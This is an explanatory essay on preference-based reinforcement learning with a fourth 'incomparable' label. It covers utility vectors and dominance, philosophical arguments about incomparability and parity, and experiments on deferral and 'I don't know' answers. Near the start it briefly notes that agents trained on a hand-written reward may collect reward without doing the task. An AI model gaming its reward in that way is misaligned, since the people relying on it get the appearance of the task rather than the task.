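# Learning from Comparisons When Options Can Be Incomparable

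## What are the four possible outcomes of a comparison?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent from human judgements about its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number, the reward, after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. The rule that produces these rewards is hard to write well. Small errors in it can change the agent's behaviour a great deal, and the agent may find ways to collect reward without doing the task. Preference-based methods replace the rule with a person, the labeller, who states which of two complete runs of behaviour, or trajectories, is better.

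Suppose a labeller watches two car trips between the same two addresses and is asked which is better. Trip A takes 20 minutes, and the car follows others closely and brakes hard several times. Trip B takes 30 minutes, with wide gaps and gentle braking throughout. If the form offers only "A" and "B", the labeller picks one. If it also offers "equal", some people will choose that. None of these answers fits a person who thinks A is clearly better for speed and B for safety, but has no settled rate for trading time against risk.

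In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) also let the labeller answer that two options are incomparable. The idea goes back to *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, a December 2025 master's thesis by Bianconi, one of these colleagues. In the thesis, an automated car has to arrive quickly, keep everyone safe, obey traffic law and keep its passengers comfortable. Bianconi points out that it is difficult to express all these goals as numbers, but fairly easy to look at two trips and notice that each is better in some respects. The same conflict arises when people compare a language model's answers, because complete answers are seldom brief.

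### From labels to behaviour

Most methods of this kind work in two steps. First they fit a reward function to the labels, so that the trajectories people preferred get higher totals than the ones they rejected. Then they train a policy, the rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation, to collect as much of the fitted reward as possible. The second step uses the same algorithms as training on a hand-written reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, showed people short clips of behaviour and aimed to train an agent that did what they preferred while asking them as few questions as possible. A fitted reward helps because it can score pairs that no person has seen. In Bianconi's general scheme, the steps repeat: the current policy generates new trajectories, the labeller compares some of them, and the method refits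 the reward and then the policy.

The first step needs a comparison model, a formula that turns the merits of two trajectories into a probability for each label. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each trajectory a single number, its utility U, and sets

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U(A) − U(B))))

where A ≻ B means that the labeller prefers A to B. The right-hand side is the sigmoid of the utility difference, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1.

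Suppose the labeller cares only about speed, and a trip earns one point for every five minutes it finishes under 40. A 20-minute trip then has utility 4 and a 25-minute trip has utility 3. The difference is 1, so the labeller picks the faster trip with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. If the 20-minute trip is compared with a 30-minute trip instead, the difference is 2 and the probability rises to 0.88. If both trips take 20 minutes, the probability of picking either one is exactly one half. Adding ten points to every trip would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference in utility.

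Fitting starts from the labels and searches for the utilities that make them most probable. In most work, the utility is a weighted sum of measurable features of the trajectory, such as minutes taken or the number of hard stops, so the search is over the weights.

Whatever the weights, each trip gets one number, and for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Such a model therefore rests on the assumption that the labeller can rank any two trips or call them equal. Decision theorists call this the completeness axiom.

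### Several numbers per trip

Drago and colleagues give each trajectory a utility vector, a list of d numbers with one for each objective. With speed and safety as the objectives, d is 2. If we pair the speed points from above with an invented safety score from 0 to 4, trip A might get (4, 1) and trip B (2, 3). The utility difference, δ, is the first trip's vector minus the second's, which here is (2, −2).

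One trip dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Let trip C be a 25-minute drive with the same close following and hard braking as A. Its vector is (3, 1). A dominates C because the two are equally risky and A is faster. Neither A nor B dominates the other.

For a labeller who judges by dominance and makes no mistakes, the signs in δ fix the label.

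| Label | Judgement | Pattern in δ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ≻ | the first trip is better | no entry negative, at least one positive | A against C: (1, 0) |
| ≺ | the second trip is better | no entry positive, at least one negative | C against A: (−1, 0) |
| ≈ | the trips are equally good (indifference) | every entry zero | A against an exact repeat of A: (0, 0) |
| ∥ | neither is better, and they are not equal (incomparability) | at least one entry positive and one negative | A against B: (2, −2) |

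Real labellers are less consistent, so Drago and colleagues treat the label as a random draw whose probabilities depend on δ through a formula that extends Bradley–Terry. Bianconi cautions that any such scheme is a model of the labeller, and that an actual person may choose a label in a quite different way.

Adding up the scores to get one number requires weights, which the labeller never stated, and the choice of weights changes the result. With equal weights, trips A and B both total 5, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability of one half that the labeller picks A, the same as for two identical trips. If safety counts double, the totals become 6 and 8, and the probability drops to 0.12.

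Conflict also becomes more common as the number of objectives grows. With two objectives, two of the four possible patterns of plus and minus in δ are conflicts. With three objectives, six of the eight patterns are conflicts, and with five, thirty of the thirty-two are. Unless the objectives tend to rise and fall together, most pairs soon have no dominant option.

### Why the count comes to four

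All four labels come out of a single relation, "at least as good as". Hamadi and Kaci (2019), in *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures*, a paper on the assignment of French school-leavers to universities, give the standard construction. Ask whether A is at least as good as B, and then whether B is at least as good as A. There are four pairs of answers:

- yes and no: the labeller prefers A;
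- no and yes: the labeller prefers B;
- yes and yes: the labeller is indifferent;
- no and no: the trips are incomparable.

Strict preference accounts for two of the four outcomes because either trip can be the preferred one. Indifference is the third and incomparability the fourth, and each counts only once because it is the same whichever trip comes first. Some authors count strict preference once, regardless of direction, and so have three relations. *Extended Preference Structures in MultiCriteria Decision Aid*, by Tsoukiàs and Vincke, does this and reports that ordinary true-or-false logic allows no others. The completeness axiom rules out incomparability, the "no and no" case, in advance.

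An indifferent labeller accepts both statements, while a labeller who finds the trips incomparable rejects both.

### Telling "incomparable" from "equal"

Equality and incomparability are easy to confuse in practice because the labeller declines to choose in both cases. A test from philosophy distinguishes them by comparing B with A+, a trip that is one minute shorter than A but otherwise identical, with vector (4.2, 1). If A and B were equal, A+ would have to be better than B because it is better than A, so the one-minute improvement would settle the choice. If A and B are incomparable, that improvement may not settle it. A+ is still less safe than B, δ is now (2.2, −2), and the labeller can still decline to choose.

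The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out this argument: if A is neither better nor worse than B, and A+ is better than A but not better than B, then A and B are not equally good. The best-known example is Joseph Raz's, a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, yet a slightly improved legal career still does not seem better than the musical one. Ruth Chang named this the Small Improvement Argument. Versions about preferences rather than values are older. Leonard Savage hinted at one in 1954, and Duncan Luce published another in 1958, crediting it to Howard Raiffa.

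Philosophers disagree about what the argument establishes. One objection is that the options are ranked but people don't know the ranking. Another, associated with John Broome and others, is that "at least as good as" is vague in the way that "bald" is vague. On this view, one of the three familiar relations (better, worse, equal) may hold between the two careers, but it is indeterminate which. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) accepts the argument but concludes that two things can compare in a further way, which Chang calls being "on a par". Mozart and Michelangelo might be on a par in creativity because neither is more creative and they are too different to be equally creative, yet they are still comparable.

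Chang's relation is also a fourth one, so it is easily confused with the label ∥. The label means only that the labeller neither prefers one trip nor judges them equal, so a labeller who thought the trips on a par would use it too. Philosophers often reserve "incomparable" for cases where no positive relation holds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "incommensurable" for the broader condition that ∥ expresses.

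A more practical problem for anyone collecting labels is that a labeller may judge trips on a single scale but miss small differences. B might lie halfway between A and A+, too close to either to rank, while the gap between A and A+ is just wide enough to notice. Saving a minute then doesn't settle the choice between A and B, even though no objectives conflict. A larger improvement helps to tell missed differences from conflicting objectives. On a single scale, a big enough gain always wins, whereas under strict dominance no gain in speed makes up for even a tiny loss in safety. Few people are that strict, and most would accept a slight extra risk to save two hours, so dominance is best read as an idealisation of how people judge.

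### Three trips

Incomparability also differs from a tie in that it is not transitive, as the trips A, B and C show. Comparing A with B gives (2, −2), so A ∥ B. Comparing B with C gives (−1, 2), so B ∥ C. But comparing A with C gives (1, 0), so A ≻ C, even though both trips are incomparable with B.

Exact indifference is transitive, so if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. Incomparability is not, so recording ∥ as a tie is unsafe. Recording A ∥ B and B ∥ C as ties would require U(A) = U(B) and U(B) = U(C), but the third label requires U(A) > U(C), and no single-number utilities satisfy all three conditions. Two numbers per trip can represent all three labels, for example (4, 1) for A, (2, 3) for B and (3, 1) for C.

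The labels on A–B and B–C leave the label on A–C entirely open. If C has the vector (5, 1), it beats A; if it has (4, 1), the two are equal; and if it has (3, 2), they are incomparable. C is incomparable to B in all three cases, so learning how A and C compare requires asking about that pair directly.

### Conflict, missing information and abstention

People may decline to rank two options for reasons unrelated to objectives. *A new axiomatic foundation of the partial comparability theory* (Tsoukiàs and Vincke, 1995) names two main sources of incomparability, ignorance and conflict, and gives an example in which both occur. Five examiners each assess five candidates, a to e. Under the rule that combines their verdicts, one candidate counts as at least as good as another if at least three examiners think so and fewer than two strictly prefer the other. Of the ten pairs of candidates, the rule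 ranks one, ties one, and leaves eight incomparable.

Those eight do not all have the same cause. Hardly anyone took a side on b and c, with at most one examiner ranking b above c and at most one ranking c above b. The examiners split over b and e, with at least two strictly in favour of each. Calling both pairs "incomparable" hides this difference, so Tsoukiàs and Vincke moved to a logic in which a statement can be true, false, neither or both, and obtained ten relations where ordinary logic gives three. They rejected the more popular remedy, fuzzy logic, which gives each statement a degree of credibility, because a low degree can mean either strong evidence against the statement or no evidence at all.

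The same distinction applies to the two trips, with objectives in place of examiners. A labeller may decline to choose because information is missing, for example if the recording of trip B stops before a busy junction, or if nobody explained whether "safe" refers to the passengers or to everyone on the road. A longer recording or a clearer question would fix this. A labeller who knows that A is faster and B is safer isn't missing information of this kind. In their companion paper, Tsoukiàs and Vincke list conflict, alongside preference and equivalence, among the conclusions that a person can reach with "very clear and sufficient information".

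Drago and colleagues adopt the distinction. They separate conflict between the options from incomplete data, ambiguous requests and a degree of irrationality in the labeller, and they model only the conflict. In learning from four-way comparisons, ∥ therefore stands for a real conflict between objectives.

Labellers might not keep to that meaning. Bianconi mentions a case that fits neither side well. Two chess games that start from different positions may be hard to compare because they pose different problems, even if the labeller sees every move. Such cases could arise in practice, since the clips that Christiano and colleagues used also generally began from different situations. A person who presses "incomparable" on such a pair is not reporting a trade-off between objectives, but you can't tell this from the label alone.

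Abstention is the outcome most similar to incomparability and most likely to be confused with it. In machine learning, a "reject option" lets a program withhold a prediction when it is too uncertain, and labellers can do the same. Drago and colleagues use dominance to distinguish abstention from incomparability. An unsure labeller might abstain on any pair, including one where the first trip is both faster and safer but the picture is blurred. There can be no conflict in that pair, so ∥ would be the wrong label.

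Existing datasets contain abstentions that look like a fourth outcome. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) describes a system in which a language model compares two stretches of traffic control on each objective and on the balance between objectives. The model answers 1 or 2 for a clear preference, or 0 if it is not confident, and the system leaves out every pair marked 0. Some of those pairs may well be real conflicts between objectives, but the model was told to use 0 for low confidence, so nobody can tell afterwards which ones are.

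*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) is even closer in form. Its annotators compare two answers to a question and choose one of four buttons: A, B, tie, or "both bad / cannot judge". The last covers pairs in which both answers are wrong or malformed, as well as items that nobody can judge reliably. Two wrong answers need not involve a trade-off, so reusing this label as ∥ would train a model to find trade-offs in pairs that have none.

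## Is it rational to leave two options unranked, and do people do it?

A labeller who answers "incomparable" violates the completeness axiom, which requires a person to rank any two options or find them equal. Economists often include completeness in their definition of "rational". Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, point to a well-known graduate textbook whose first definition calls preferences rational when they are complete and transitive. By that standard, answering "incomparable" is irrational, and there would be little point in training an agent on such answers.

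John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded modern utility theory in the 1940s, were less committed to the axiom. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) quotes them asking the reader to accept "for the moment" that a person can rank any two imagined events. Elsewhere they concede that it may be more realistic to allow for someone who can say neither which of two alternatives is preferable nor that they are equally desirable. They expected a theory without the axiom to need a utility with several dimensions, and they did not pursue such a theory because it looked more complicated.

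Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that all the axioms of utility theory misdescribe real people to some degree, but that completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" and is hard to accept even as an ideal. Some choices are so hypothetical that a person will never face them and has no honest answer to give. Others are too complex to decide by intuition. A person may also have rough preferences without exact ones. For example, someone might prefer a cup of cocoa to a gamble with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, prefer the gamble if the odds are reversed, and still refuse to name the odds at which the gamble and the cocoa are equally good. Aumann doubted that rationality requires a decision in such cases.

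Completeness requires a person to have a view about every pair of options, whereas transitivity only constrains how their preferences fit together. It isn't obvious what error a person makes by having no view about a pair. The usual answer is that someone with gaps in their ranking may accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off, though this depends on the rule they use to choose.

Amartya Sen called a gap in a ranking "tentative" when it comes from ignorance and "assertive" when it comes from conflict (recalled in Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022, *Choice, deferral, and consistency*). Aumann's hypothetical and complex cases could well be tentative, in which case ∥ is not meant to record them.

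### Several utilities instead of one

Much of utility theory holds without completeness. Aumann kept the other axioms and still obtained a utility function u. If a person prefers x to y, then u(x) > u(y), but a higher number no longer implies a preference. For example, adding up speed and safety might give trip A 5 points, trip B 5 and trip C 4. These totals match the labeller's preference for A over C. They also put B above C, a pair the labeller leaves unranked, and the scores alone don't show which of the two differences reflects a preference.

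One of Aumann's theorems was false as first stated. His correction, *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1964), gives conditions under which it holds. One is that a finite number of linear functions define the preference order, which is roughly the case of a person who judges by a short, fixed list of considerations.

Later results replaced the single function with a set. Efe Ok (2002) gave conditions under which a list of utilities represents an incomplete ranking exactly, so that x is at least as good as y when no entry in x's list is lower than the matching entry in y's. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Ok (2004) did the same for lotteries, which are options with uncertain outcomes. In their representation there is a set U of utility functions such that, for any lotteries p and q,

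p ≽ q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where ≽ means "at least as good as" and E_p[u] is the average utility that p yields under u. If the members of U disagree about which lottery is better, the person has no ranking. If U has only one member, completeness returns and the formula becomes ordinary expected utility.

Suppose coffee has value 0, tea has value 1, and the cocoa drinker can say only that cocoa lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Representing these preferences takes two utility functions. One, u₁, assigns cocoa 0.4, and the other, u₂, assigns it 0.6. A gamble that gives tea with probability t and coffee otherwise has expected utility t under both.

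| Chance of tea (t) | Under u₁ (cocoa 0.4) | Under u₂ (cocoa 0.6) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | cocoa | cocoa | prefers cocoa |
| 0.50 | gamble | cocoa | no ranking |
| 0.55 | gamble | cocoa | no ranking |
| 0.75 | gamble | gamble | prefers the gamble |

Raising the chance of tea from 0.50 to 0.55 improves the gamble but leaves the two options unranked, as in the small-improvement test. Adding a third utility that puts cocoa at 0.5 would not change the preferences, because whenever u₁ and u₂ rank two options the same way, the third does too. Different sets of utilities can therefore represent the same preferences.

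Under strict dominance, the members of U are the objectives themselves, but they can also be weighted sums of the objectives. A less strict labeller might be sure only that a point of safety is worth between half a point and two points of speed. This labeller's two utilities are speed plus half of safety, and speed plus twice safety. Trip A scores 4.5 and 6 on these, and trip B scores 3.5 and 8, so the pair remains unranked. A 15-minute trip with a safety score of 2 gets 6 and 9, which beats B on both utilities, so this labeller accepts its lower safety in exchange for more speed.

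Drago and colleagues point out that computing the smallest number of utilities that fits a person's ranking of finitely many options is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. They assume the number of objectives is known in advance.

Truman Bewley's model instead keeps one utility function and allows a range of beliefs. Suppose one gamble pays $9 if a dictionary's next word of the day is not a verb and $11 if it is, and another pays $14 if it is not a verb and $2 if it is. For someone who cares only about average winnings, the two are equally good when the chance of a verb is 5/14, or about 36%. A person who thinks the chance is somewhere between 30% and 40% can't rank them, since the second gamble is better at 30% and the first is better at 40%. Learning the true odds would let this person rank the gambles. It wouldn't help the cocoa drinker, who already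 knows the odds and can't rank the options because of taste.

### Inferring indecision from choices

If a person must choose and picks A on some days and B on others, they may consider the two equally good, or they may not rank them at all. Economists long believed that preferences revealed by choices had to be complete, in part because an observer could interpret such choices as indifference. *Indifference or indecisiveness?* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) showed that choices can sometimes distinguish the two cases.

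Their idea, as restated in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022), is to look at third options. Suppose a person never shows a strict preference between x and y. The person counts as indifferent only if x and y beat the same options and lose to the same options. Otherwise the person is indecisive between them. For example, suppose someone varies between trips A and B and between trips B and C, but always picks A over C. Trip A beats C and trip B doesn't, so this person can't be indifferent between A and B.

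When options are incomparable, choices from larger menus can violate the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, a standard consistency condition. Offered all three trips, our labeller accepts A or B but never C, which A dominates. Yet the labeller accepts C when only B and C are available, which under the axiom reveals C to be at least as good as B. Anyone who accepts B from the larger menu should then accept C too. Eliaz and Ok weaken the axiom so that a person must accept an option from a menu only if, for each option they do accept from that menu, they have accepted it at least once when that other option was available. The labeller never accepts C when A is available, so rejecting C is consistent.

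The test requires a suitable third option, because without C nothing would distinguish indecision about A and B from indifference. It also requires knowing every option the person would accept, which a single choice doesn't show. Repeating the question helps, but the test counts an option as acceptable if the person ever picks it, even by mistake. Ok and Tserenjigmid describe someone who picks x over y 99 times in 100. This person seems more likely to prefer x and occasionally err than to consider the two tied, so Ok and Tserenjigmid treat such tests as necessary conditions and not as proof.

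The same pattern can also arise when people compare options on a single scale but miss small differences. B may be too close to both A and C to rank, while the gap between A and C is noticeable. Ok and Tserenjigmid show that a choice model with a threshold for noticing differences satisfies their definition of choice without strict preference. The test can therefore rule out exact indifference, but it can't show that two objectives conflict.

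### Rival accounts of the gap

A defender of completeness can accept that people decline to rank trips and still maintain that a ranking exists. On this view, the labeller would trade minutes for safety at some rate but hasn't worked out what it is. Drivers make this trade whenever they decide how fast to go. But if a fixed rate lies behind such decisions, different ways of asking people about it should give roughly the same rate.

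An experiment by Amos Tversky and colleagues (1988), which Cailloux and Destercke describe, suggests that people do leave some options unranked. One programme would clean a polluted beach completely for $750,000 a year, and another would clean it partially for $250,000. When 104 people chose between them directly, 48% took the full clean-up. Another 170 people saw the two programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the figure that would make them equally good. Only 12% of their answers implied a preference for the full clean-up. Cailloux and Destercke define a preference as an attraction that stays the same when irrelevant details change, so they count this result as evidence against completeness.

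The argument depends heavily on that definition. Everyone in the experiment gave a definite answer, and nobody could call the programmes incomparable. Similar reversals also occur where objectives don't obviously conflict. In another study by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people's choice between two responses to an epidemic depended on whether the description counted lives saved or deaths. Unstable answers make a fixed exchange rate less believable, but they don't show that the person giving them is torn between objectives.

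John Broome uses a different argument to conclude that the comparison is vague. He considers a series of versions of trip A, each a little faster than the last. B is better than the slowest versions and worse than the fastest, and in between neither verdict seems true. If the cases in between were strictly incomparable, it would be false that either trip is better. But the border between these cases and the ones where A is better is surely blurred. Near that border, "B is better" would be false while "A is better" would be neither true nor false. Broome holds that this difference is enough to make A better, which contradicts the assumption that the case is borderline. So if the borders are blurred, the whole middle zone must be vague and not incomparable. Critics, including Erik Carlson, reject the claim that this difference makes A better.

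Ruth Chang's case for parity also uses a series of small steps. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an invented bad painter, so the two are comparable. Chang then imagines improving Talentlessi little by little until the painter is as good as Michelangelo. She argues that one small improvement in a single respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. That leaves parity as the relation between them. This reasoning resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to make the difference, and it's fair to distrust it for that reason. Chang argues separately that such cases aren't merely vague. A coin toss can settle whether to call a borderline man bald, with no further question to answer, whereas a coin toss between two careers leaves the real question unanswered.

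The formula with the set U is compatible with all of these accounts. U might contain the exchange rates that could turn out to be the person's own, or the permissible ways of making a vague "better" precise. Wlodek Rabinowicz similarly analyses parity as a case where it is permissible to prefer either option. The accounts differ on what should happen with further thought. If a hidden rate exists, reflection should narrow U and the labeller should use ∥ less often. Broome's and Chang's accounts don't require this. A single round of labels can't decide between the accounts, but asking the same people again after they have had time to think could provide some evidence.

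### Putting off the choice

Costa-Gomes and colleagues quote a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to a bookshop, found two attractive encyclopedias and bought neither. He would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there. A second encyclopedia gives someone with a complete ranking no reason to reject both.

Tversky and Eldar Shafir (1992) tested this with a hypothetical one-day sale of CD players. When the shop offered a popular Sony for $99, 66% of people said they would buy it and 34% would wait to learn more about the various models. When it also offered a better Aiwa for $169, 27% chose each player and 46% waited. The trade-off between price and quality seems to have made more people wait. In a third version, the second player was an inferior Aiwa for $105, and only 24% waited, while 73% chose the Sony.

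The third version also contained two players, so the extra effort of reading a second description can't explain why people waited. Ignorance still might explain it, because people who waited did so explicitly to learn more, and the pair with the trade-off gave them more reason to. The experiment also doesn't distinguish conflict from indifference, since two equally good players would divide buyers evenly too.

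Ravi Dhar (1997) found that people were more likely to choose neither option when the two were close in overall attractiveness. Adding an inferior option made them less likely to put off the choice, while adding an equally attractive one made them more likely to. This again rules out a simple effect of the number of options. Indifference or a failure to notice small differences could still explain the results, because a person who judges options on a single scale would also find it hard to separate options that are close in overall attractiveness.

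A better way to distinguish indecision from indifference is to make people give something up if they delay. Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer (2006) let people either postpone a choice between a lottery and a sum of cash for a week or commit at once to a slightly improved version of either. An indifferent person should take the improvement. Someone who postpones the choice appears to be undecided, although they may also expect to know their preferences better in a week.

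Costa-Gomes and colleagues used headsets with similar prices but different strengths, such as a famous brand or a wireless connection. In two experiments at the University of St Andrews, people saw all 26 menus of two to five headsets that could be made from a set of five. One group had to choose a headset from each menu. The other group could instead answer "I'm not choosing now" for a fee of £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. The fee applied only to the one in four people drawn to win a headset, and only on one randomly drawn menu. The analysis covered 128 people who had to choose and 154 who could defer.

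Of those who could defer, 35% did so at least once, typically on about 12 menus. The group that could defer was also somewhat more consistent, with 71% never contradicting themselves (for example, by choosing x over y in one menu and y over x in another), against 57% of the group that had to choose. This difference is statistically significant only when the two experiments are pooled. Part of it arises because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues subtracted the rate at which random choices on the same menus would be consistent, the scores were 0.61 and 0.57, a much smaller gap. In a third experiment, with pairs of lotteries, the groups did not differ significantly overall.

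Being allowed to defer made a larger difference for indecisive people than for decisive ones. A questionnaire measured how hard participants generally find decisions. Of the most indecisive third, 47% were fully consistent when they had to choose and 78% when they could defer. Of the most decisive third, 70% were fully consistent when they had to choose and 72% when they could defer. This fits the idea that forcing a choice made people less consistent only where they had no ranking to report.

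People probably didn't defer out of indifference, because deferring had a cost and an indifferent person could take either headset for free. Wanting more information doesn't seem to explain much either. Participants in the first experiment could try on the headsets before a final choice and those in the second could not, yet the two groups deferred at similar rates. Larger menus didn't produce more deferral, which is evidence against the explanation that people deferred to avoid the effort of choosing. Deferral also didn't decline as people worked through the menus, so there was no sign that they were discovering a hidden ranking, at least within one session. For 81% of the people who deferred, a model in which a person chooses only if one option beats all the others fitted better than ordinary utility maximisation, though it fitted only 30% of them perfectly.

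People may defer for reasons other than conflict. The first experiment also included menus with a single headset, where there was nothing to compare and delay could only cost money. Yet 58 participants deferred on at least one of these menus, and the researchers excluded them from the main analysis. Costa-Gomes and colleagues themselves say that deferral alone can't identify incomplete preferences.

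### Offering a fourth answer

Newer experiments try to identify indifference directly. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports a laboratory study of choices without risk in which participants could select several options from a menu, so someone indifferent between two options could choose both. Researchers could also compare a free-choice treatment with a forced-choice one. One of three models with stable preferences explained the choices of nearly 60% of participants well. Models with incomplete preferences best explained the choices of 22% of all participants, and these choices typically showed indifference as distinct from indecision. The design alone does not show whether the indecision came from conflicting objectives or from too little thought.

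In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl had people choose between a lottery with known odds and a bet with unknown odds, or leave the decision to a random device. About half behaved as a version of Bewley's model predicts, and mistakes or intransitive indifference didn't explain the pattern. This is good evidence of incomplete preferences, but the model attributes the incompleteness to people's beliefs, so the evidence concerns missing information rather than a trade-off.

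Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment is the closest match to a four-way comparison. The 639 online participants in its main sample compared gambles on whether Merriam-Webster's word of the day would be a verb. Each person compared 25 gambles with the $9/$11 gamble and the same 25 with the $14/$2 gamble. For each pair, they could rank the first gamble higher, rank the second higher, rank both exactly the same, or answer "I don't know how I rank" them. They also made all 50 comparisons with only the first two answers available.

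To encourage honest answers, Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes from the four-answer questions and later use what it learned to pick a gamble for them. The algorithm ignored any question answered with "I don't know". Guessing could therefore give it false information about a participant's tastes, and skipping an easy question would leave it with less information for picking the gamble.

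Of the participants, 39% used "I don't know" at least once, and they did so on an average of 3.3 of the 50 comparisons. It made up only 2% to 3% of all answers. Participants also distinguished it from a tie. When a gamble appeared against a copy of itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know.

When people said "I don't know", the two gambles' payoffs were on average further apart than when people called the gambles equal. This suggests that they weren't saying "I don't know" because the gambles were too close to tell apart. In comparisons with the $9/$11 gamble, the average distance between the pairs of payoffs was 6.3 for "I don't know" and 4.7 for "equal". With the $14/$2 gamble, the averages were 9.2 and 6.0. People seem to find it harder to weigh a large gain in one event against a large loss in the other than to weigh small ones. This resembles a conflict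 between objectives, although only money was at stake.

Nielsen and Rigotti also checked whether the gaps arose because people didn't know the odds. Of people who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% used "I don't know" at least once, compared with 36% of people who were sure. When about 300 new participants were given exact odds, the share was 37%, almost the same as before. Most of the gaps therefore seem to come from people's tastes, in this case how much risk they want to take.

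However, people may also say "I don't know how I rank" because they lack information. In a further test with 200 people, some payoffs were hidden behind symbols. When two gambles both paid $14 in one event and different unknown amounts in the other, 36% gave this answer. About half did when the payoffs were complicated arithmetic expressions. Across the test, 76% of people gave it at least once. Since a conflict, a hidden number or a tedious sum can all lead to this answer, only the design of the question can distinguish them.

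People took 10.5 seconds on average to say they didn't know and 8.8 seconds to state a preference. The difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold, so it is only weak evidence about effort, but it does not suggest that people said they didn't know in order to save time.

Choices became less coherent when people could no longer call two options equal or unrankable. Violations of transitivity rose from 1.7% among strict preferences (3.3% when ties are also counted) to 4.0% under forced choice. Only some of the forced-choice violations trace back to gaps in people's rankings, since 29% involved a pair that the person had elsewhere called equal or unrankable, compared with 22% of consistent comparisons.

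Participants also reversed 14% of their stated strict preferences, picking the other gamble when forced to choose. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that such reversals reveal gaps in preferences that people are unaware of, which would bring the share of participants with incomplete preferences to 98%. But random slips could easily produce a similar figure. With an independent 5% chance of slipping on each of 48 questions, a person would have a more than 90% chance of at least one reversal. A better argument is that reversals clustered on the same questions where other people said they didn't know, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two sets of gambles, and random slips alone wouldn't produce that pattern.

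Nielsen and Rigotti compare their result with earlier studies by Michèle Cohen and colleagues, Robin Cubitt and colleagues, and Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva. Across the studies, how often people left a pair unranked varied widely with what they had to do to leave it unranked.

| Way of leaving a pair unranked | Study | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Say "I do not know" and let the experimenter choose | Cohen and colleagues | about 10% |
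| Pay a small cost to defer | Costa-Gomes and colleagues | 35% |
| Say "I don't know" and have the answer ignored | Nielsen and Rigotti | 39% |
| Ask for a random draw | Agranov and Ortoleva | 50–75% |
| Say "not sure", but still name a best estimate | Cubitt and colleagues | 87% |

The tasks differed too, so the table can't isolate the effect of the answer format. The extremes make sense, though, because Cohen's participants gave up control of the outcome by admitting doubt, while Cubitt's lost nothing, since their payment depended only on their best estimate. Some people may also have asked for a random draw because they enjoy gambling. When people give four-way labels, the consequences of pressing "incomparable" probably affect how often they press it.

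## What do other comparison models do with a pair that trades off objectives?

Most preference-based methods have no label for a pair like trips A and B, where A is faster and B is safer. They can make the labeller choose, count the pair as half a vote for each trip, throw it away or record a tie. Each of these gives the learner different information about the two trips, so it learns a different reward.

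### Making the labeller choose

A forced choice does little harm if the labeller has a fixed exchange rate between the objectives. *Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) makes this assumption for household robots. A user in a hurry wants the robot to find an object fast, while a user with a sleeping child wants it to avoid bumping into things. The paper assumes that each user has weights that sum to one, such as 0 for time, 0.3 for exploring the house and 0.7 for safety. The user watches two runs and picks one, and the method applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the weighted totals to estimate the weights from these choices.

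If speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, trip A's total exceeds trip B's by 2w − 2(1 − w), or 4w − 2. The probability of picking A over B ranges from 0.12 for someone who cares only about safety to 0.88 for someone who cares only about speed. The probability of picking A over C, which is slower than A and equally risky, ranges only from 0.50 to 0.73. So for a labeller who has weights, pairs that trade off objectives are the most useful to ask about.

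A labeller with no settled rate for trading speed against safety still gives an answer when forced to choose, and the formula treats it like an answer from someone who has one. Suppose this labeller chooses on a whim and picks A seven times out of ten. The best fit is w = 0.71, which makes a point of safety worth about 0.4 points of speed. A labeller who did trade at that rate, with some noise, would produce the same data. Further pairs might expose the problem, because choices made on a whim need not fit a single rate.

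Drago and colleagues cite a related result by Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024). When answers depend on something hidden from the model, such as which criterion the person had in mind, Bradley–Terry fitting in effect ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by how often it beats the others. A trip's score then depends partly on which other trips are in the dataset.

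Hwang and colleagues let users skip pairs they can't tell apart, but do not model ties. They also let users compare groups of runs, such as one that favours safety and one that favours short paths. Comparing groups was 17.8% more effective than comparing single runs in their human evaluation, and they argue that it makes the difference between the options clearer. It would not help our labeller, who already sees the difference between A and B but has no rate for trading one objective against the other.

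### Half a vote each

Christiano and colleagues represent each label as a split of one vote between the two clips. A clear preference puts the whole vote on one clip, and a judgement that they are equally good puts half on each. If x is the difference in utility, U(A) − U(B), and σ is the sigmoid, the loss for a split vote is

−½ ln σ(x) − ½ ln σ(−x).

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when x is zero. It rises to 0.81 when x is 1 and 1.13 when x is 2, so training pushes the two utilities together. Sports statisticians do something similar when they count a draw as half a win and half a loss. This often estimates team strengths well but gives no probability for a draw.

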